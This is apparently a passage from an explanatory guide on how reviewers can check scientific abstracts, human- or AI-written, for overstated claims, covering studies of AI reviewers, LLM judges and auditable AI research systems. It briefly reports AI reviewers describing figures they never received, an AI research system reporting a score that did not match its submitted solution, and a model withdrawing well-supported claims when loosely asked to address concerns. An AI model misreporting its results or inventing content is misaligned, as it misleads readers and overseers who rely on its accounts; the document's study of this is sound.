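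Liao and colleagues discarded the judge's labels, and using them would have changed the findings. According to the judge, 30% of the claims that GPT-6-astra retracted when asked to address a reviewer's concerns were supported, and only 7% were overstated or contradicted. The two other students, who read the full papers, both called 18 changes retractions. They agreed that eight of these concerned overstated or contradicted claims and that none concerned a supported one. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper supported a claim (kappa 0.78), so people with the whole paper can make this judgement fairly consistently.

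### What a sound test needs

A sound test would use the study's results as its reference. For a trial, that means the numbers, the primary outcome, the planned analysis and any non-inferiority margin, without the authors' interpretation. Coders would judge every claim in the source text, then every claim in the generated text, against those results.

With both sets of verdicts, evaluators can count inherited and introduced errors separately. Inherited errors should be divided by the number of unsupported claims in the source, since those are the only errors a model can inherit, and introduced errors by the number of claims in the generated text. A combined total would give the same score to a model that copies ten errors and one that invents ten, although the first needs a better source text and the second may need to be replaced.

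The test should also count needless caveats, because otherwise a model could score well by qualifying everything. Coders need the full paper to tell needless caveats from warranted ones.

Finally, at least two people should code each claim independently, without knowing who or what wrote it. The researchers should report agreement for each label as well as overall. An LLM judge could then extend the test to thousands of abstracts, if it first matched the human coders on the claims they called overstated.

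## What do reviewers catch, and how can they check an abstract?

Few reviewers can assemble a team of independent coders for one abstract, but they have the full paper and can ask the authors to change a sentence before publication. However, they may not notice that a sentence needs changing. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites an earlier study in which peer reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the studies they reviewed. In that earlier study, 15% of reviewers asked the authors to add spin to the abstract's conclusion.

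Reviewers seem to do better when looking for spin is part of their job. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds medical research in the United States, must review and publish a final report on every project it funds. Its reviewers and editors check that authors interpret their results objectively. For *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, two raters read the comments on 64 of these reports. Reviewers or editors had identified spin in 55, and authors addressed the comments on 47 of those. Most comments concerned selective reporting or interpretation, and only five reports received one about an unjustified causal claim.

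These results are consistent with the 80% figure. The raters counted only what PCORI's reviewers had found, so nobody knows how much they missed. Causal claims may have been rare in the reports, or the reviewers may have overlooked them.

### Editing and reviewing GPT-4o's abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how people edit and judge generated abstracts. The study used 45 computer science papers from leading conferences in 2024. GPT-4o extracted about 1,000 words of background and findings from each paper, excluding the abstract, and then used them to write a new abstract.

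The researchers recruited 300 people with computer science backgrounds to act as authors, and 297 gave usable responses. Each person edited three abstracts, with the extracts shown alongside, and could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. The researchers randomly assigned them either the original human-written abstracts or GPT-4o's, and told only some of them the source.

Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the paper's original abstract on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and the majority decided. Most of the 159 reviewers were graduate students, and nobody told them who or what had written the abstracts.

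| Abstract | Author knew the source | Average edit, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Authors who didn't know the source edited GPT-4o's abstracts less than the human ones and rated GPT-4o's as slightly more readable (73 against 68 out of 100). Authors with doctorates, however, edited GPT-4o's abstracts more than the human ones. Authors edited significantly less when they learned that a person had written the abstract, but not when they learned that GPT-4o had written it (P = .18). None of the differences in acceptance was significant.

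We can't conclude from the reviews that GPT-4o's claims were as well supported as the human authors', because the reviewers never saw the papers. If an original abstract overstated a result, an edited version that repeated the overstatement would look right to them. Reviewers also earned a bonus when their score was close to the median of three reviewers' scores, which rewarded guessing what others would think.

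The researchers measured edits mainly by their length and style. Authors who edited GPT-4o's abstracts, for instance, made the sentences more cohesive and used fewer nouns in place of verbs. In an interview after the experiment, one author said they always double-check because language models hallucinate. But the researchers did not count how often edits removed or added unsupported claims.

### The same paper in more confident words

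Authors also increasingly face AI reviewers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 21% of 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but even if only half of the flagged reviews were entirely AI-generated, there would be about 8,000 of them.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested whether LLM reviewers respond to wording when the research stays the same. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. They instructed it to leave the scientific content alone. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance.

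| AI reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

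All six preferred the confident version, though the size of the preference varied a lot. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL accepted nearly everything, so their decisions almost never changed.

Some of the changed decisions are noise. In another comparison, the two versions differed in whether the English resembled a native speaker's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only one version for 16% of papers, but these cases split almost evenly between the two styles. When the versions differed in confidence, the split was 21.0% to 2.8%, which chance can't explain.

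The hedged versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. The confident versions had 0.8, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them, so the experiment is better evidence that heavy hedging lowers scores than that confident wording raises them. It also tested whole papers, and the effect on an abstract alone could be different.

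This seems to conflict with the finding by Liao and colleagues that deleting needless caveats lowered AI reviewers' scores. But the two experiments changed different things. The caveats in the earlier experiment mostly stated what the results did not show, which made a single paragraph look sounder to reviewers who couldn't see the rest of the paper. In the newer experiment, words such as "appears" and "seem" spread doubt through a whole paper without identifying a specific limit. AI reviewers may reward explicit limits and punish vague doubt, but no published experiment appears to have tested both on the same text.

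Either way, the scores changed even though the evidence stayed the same. An author who chose wording to raise an AI review score could delete a hedge that is necessary given the data, or add a needless caveat.

AI reviewers may also miss plain mistakes. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When they received the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors.

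### Automatic checks

Reviewers get better answers from a model when they ask narrower questions. Tests by Koechli and colleagues on cancer trials suggest a check that takes two short prompts. The reviewer asks a model whether the trial met its primary outcome, first showing it only the abstract's conclusion and then the whole abstract. If the answer changes from yes to no, the conclusion may be misleading.

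With OpenAI's o1, this method flagged ten of the 104 trials that had missed their primary outcome. Two of the ten were false alarms, but six had conclusions that left out the primary outcome. For comparison, one of the researchers read ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, and only one had a conclusion that left out the result for the trial as a whole.

The method probably misses a lot of spin, but nobody checked all 104 abstracts for it, so the miss rate is unknown. If authors overstate the result in both the results section and the conclusion, the model's answer may be yes both times. The model must also be good enough to benefit from the extra text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose only from 87% to 90% with the full abstract, so a change in its answer would be weaker evidence of spin. Koechli and colleagues don't recommend full automation, and they suggest a question that a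 person can ask instead: "Are the results for the primary endpoint clearly recognizable in the conclusion?"

A panel of models may be better than a single model at catching errors that a model introduces when summarising an abstract. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, split summaries of cancer research into single facts. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked each fact against the source's title and abstract. The individual models agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.40), as did the human experts (0.43). But when four of the five models had to approve a fact, the panel's verdicts agreed fairly well with the experts' combined verdicts (0.67). Like other checks against the abstract, the panel would miss errors that were already in it.

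A more detailed prompt improved the generated summaries of trial abstracts that the newsletter *Trial Files* sends to doctors. Zorcic and colleagues began with the prompt "Summarize this abstract" and later listed the details they wanted. The share of summaries with the correct sample size rose from 44.8% to 85.4%, and the share with the correct comparison groups from 75.8% to 94.7%. A missing detail counted as an error, so part of the gain came from including more details.

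In a later check of 30 summaries from autumn 2025, two had errors about the comparison treatment, one about the sample size and one about the primary outcome. Neither check covered how strongly the summaries stated their conclusions.

The 43 subscribers who answered a survey, about 7% of the total, gave the newsletter an average of 4.7 out of 5. These ratings are useful feedback on the format, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the trial supports it.

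The abstract of the *Trial Files* paper has a minor error of its own. It states that all respondents agreed that the newsletter made it easier to keep up to date, but the results show that 42 agreed and one was neutral. A reviewer could have found this in a minute by checking the sentence against the results.

### A procedure for checking an abstract

The most useful habit is to read the results before the abstract. Comparing the abstract with the discussion catches some overstatement, because abstracts made firmer claims than discussions in most of the journals that Thelwall examined. But authors often make the same unsupported claim in both places, and the comparison misses it.

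1. **Read the methods and results.** Note who took part, what the researchers compared, which outcome they chose in advance, and the main result with its uncertainty.
2. **List every claim in the abstract.** "Safe and effective" is two claims. Include the title if it states a finding.
3. **Find the result behind each claim.** Write down the table, figure or sentence. If there isn't one, ask the authors for it.
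4. **Compare the claim with the result.** Check the population, the outcome, the size of the effect, the uncertainty and any causal wording. A non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal.
5. **Trace each recommendation back to a finding.** Look for evidence at every step, from association to cause to an effect worth having in the people concerned.
6. **Mark each caveat that has no source.** Ask which result or feature of the study it refers to. It may still be correct, because the authors know things that aren't in the paper.
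7. **Look for what is missing.** The usual candidates are the primary outcome, harms and results that went the other way.

Each comment should quote the sentence in the abstract and point to the relevant result in the paper. This protects the authors from the reviewer's own mistakes, which are common. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) checked reviewers' comments against the papers and found that the paper refuted 18.2% of the concrete claims. Of those refuted claims, 89.1% assumed that something was missing from the paper. Some of these reviewers may have been right at the time, because the check used the final version and authors could have added the missing part after the review. It is still worth searching the paper before writing "the authors do not report".

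A second reviewer is also worth having. When two committees reviewed the same paper, only about a third of one committee's points also appeared in the other's reviews. But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy, since the papers refuted points raised by both committees about as often as points raised by only one.

### The procedure applied to a published abstract

The abstract of Hazra and colleagues' own paper is good practice, since the table above has the main results to check it against. People wrote the abstract and used software to correct the grammar, but the check is the same for a generated one.

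| Claim in the abstract | Result in the paper | Comment to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Without source information, authors edit human-written abstracts more than AI-generated ones. | 310 against 245 characters, a significant difference. Authors with doctorates edited the AI-generated ones more. | "The results support this as an average. Please mention that it reversed for authors with doctorates." |
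| After disclosure, the amount of editing "converges". | 248 against 211 characters (P = .14). | "A non-significant difference does not show that the amounts are the same. Please test whether disclosure changed the gap." |
| Reviewer decisions "remain unaffected by the source of the abstract". | Acceptance was 73.0% against 70.6% without disclosure and 73.6% against 77.3% with it. | "Please write 'did not differ significantly' and give a confidence interval." |
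| Careful edits to AI-generated abstracts, when authors know the source, "improve the chance of acceptance". | 77.3% with disclosure against 70.6% without (P = .08). | "The difference is not significant. You also randomised disclosure, not editing, so 'improve' is too strong. Please report the two rates." |
| AI-generated abstracts can become as acceptable as human ones "with minimal revision". | Average edits of 211 and 245 characters. No group of unedited abstracts went to reviewers. | "Please replace 'minimal' with the amount of editing." |
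| "Perceptions of AI authorship, rather than objective quality" explain much of the editing. | Telling authors that AI wrote the abstract did not significantly change their editing (P = .18). | "Your first study attributes the difference mainly to the text itself, such as its readability. Please remove this claim or explain the conflict." |
| The findings show the importance of disclosing the source. | Disclosure significantly reduced edits to human-written abstracts. It did not significantly change acceptance. | "What would disclosure improve, and which result shows it?" |

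The claims about acceptance and about perceptions most need changing, because a reader might act on them. The others mostly need a number or a more careful verb.

If we treat the abstracts as independent, the published figures allow a rough check of the two claims of no difference. Without disclosure, the acceptance rate for GPT-4o's abstracts could plausibly be anywhere from 11 percentage points below the rate for human abstracts to 6 points above it. Disclosure narrowed the gap in editing by about 28 characters, but the 95% interval runs from a widening of 51 to a narrowing of 106. The data are consistent with "unaffected" and "converges", but they don't establish either.

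A reviewer who compared this abstract only with the paper's conclusion would have missed most of these problems. The conclusion also suggests that careful editing can lead to higher acceptance, and it states that AI-generated abstracts received more extensive edits when authors knew the source, although the average edit fell from 245 to 211 characters.

The abstract contains no unsupported caveats. If a model revised it and added "tiredness may have influenced the participants' edits", a reviewer would comment, "Which result suggests this? If none does, please delete it", because nothing in the results concerns tiredness. The abstract omits a more useful caveat, that all the papers were in computer science and all the generated abstracts came from GPT-4o.

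### What authors can supply

Reviewers shouldn't have to search for the evidence behind every claim, so they can ask the authors for a list that links each sentence of the abstract to its source. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe four types of claim and the evidence each needs. Their standard is for papers written by AI systems, but they intend it to apply to human authors too.

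| Type of claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Citation, such as "an earlier trial showed a benefit" | The cited paper, with content that matches the description |
| Number, such as "accuracy was 87%" | The recorded output or measurement that contains the number |
| Method, such as "we adjusted for age" | The code or procedure that did it |
| Conclusion, such as "our method outperforms the standard one" | The numbers and methods that it depends on, and the reasoning from them |

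ScientistOne is a system that carries out whole research projects and keeps these links as it writes. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it produced 15 papers with 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them (98.1%) matched a line in the experiment's log. The researchers examined the other 12 and found only two to four real errors.

Records like these make it easy to find a reported score that doesn't match the submitted solution. A paper by another system, The AI Scientist-v2, reported a score of 25.39, but the solution submitted with it had scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version of the experiment. A reviewer who saw only the paper would have had no reason to doubt the reported score.

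But a traceable number is not enough to support a conclusion. Meng and colleagues allowed a 5% difference between the paper and the log, which is more than the gain some machine-learning papers report. Inflated descriptions such as "near-optimal" also passed, because they contain no number to look up. The researchers ran four further checks on 75 papers from five systems, covering scores, rule-breaking code, references and whether the code matched the described method. None directly tested whether a conclusion followed from the results.

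Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims more broadly. They compared their own research system, XCIENTIST, with three others on three computing projects. For each claim, they checked whether the cited source supported the idea, the code matched the described method, or the experiment supported the conclusion.

XCIENTIST had unresolved problems in 3.6% to 16.7% of claims, depending on the project and the question. These percentages are not error rates, because only three of the 29 problems among 362 records were confirmed mismatches. In the other 26, the auditors couldn't find enough evidence to decide. For the question closest to checking an abstract, whether experiments supported conclusions, XCIENTIST had problems in 8 of 137 records (6%), compared with 25% to 45% for the other systems.

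A reviewer who sees no evidence for a claim should ask about it, because the follow-up found support for most such claims, but far from all. GPT-6-astra searched for more evidence on the undecided records, with access to the web. It found support for 22 of XCIENTIST's 26 records, a mismatch in one, and nothing decisive for three. For the other systems, it found support for 113 of 172 records and mismatches in 34.

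These verdicts are uncertain too, since human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 labels they checked, partly because they found more records. Both teams also audited their own systems alongside their competitors', and Wang and colleagues used different claims for each system. The results are better evidence that record-keeping makes checking easier than that either system's conclusions are right.

### Checklists and journal rules

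Many journals ask authors to follow a reporting checklist, such as CONSORT for trials or PRISMA for systematic reviews. These checklists are good at exposing missing information, but they can require an abstract to have an interpretation without testing whether the results justify it. For example, every abstract by GPT-3.5 passed CONSORT's item on conclusions, even though most did not adequately report the primary outcome. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* calls for guidelines that address spin directly, because the current ones do not.

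If a journal reserves causal language for randomised trials, the reviewer of an observational study can ask for "was associated with" instead. At other journals, authors may be able to justify a causal claim, and the reviewer can ask them to state the assumption it depends on.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that several major conferences have responded to AI-written text and reviews with bans and detection. According to James and colleagues, recent machine-learning conferences allow language models to assist reviewers but not to influence decisions. Reviewers should therefore check the venue's policy before giving a manuscript to a chatbot. Even if they know whether a model wrote a sentence, they still have to check whether the results support it.

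### The cost in time

No published study appears to have timed the full procedure, but the experiment by Hazra and colleagues gives a rough lower limit. A quarter of their reviewers finished within 68 minutes. Most had 20 pairs of abstracts to compare and the rest had nine, so this is about three to eight minutes per pair. Tracing claims to tables in an unfamiliar paper will take longer.

A reviewer with little time should start with the main conclusion, any claim with a causal verb and any recommendation, because readers are most likely to use these. A list of sources from the authors saves the most time, and the reviewer can first check the claims that have no source listed.

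Software like the system James and colleagues built can do some of the searching. A reviewer can use the evidence it retrieves for each claim and ignore its overstatement score. An AI reviewer's overall rating is less useful, because unnecessary caveats may raise it.

The wording of a reviewer's comment matters more now that authors may paste it straight into a model. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, a general request to address a reviewer's concerns led GPT-6-astra to weaken or withdraw many claims, including some that the papers supported. A comment like "The conclusions are overstated" risks the same result. With "Please change 'improve' to 'did not significantly change' in the fourth sentence and leave the rest", the model is much less likely to change other claims. The reviewer should still compare the whole revised abstract with the previous version, in case it has.
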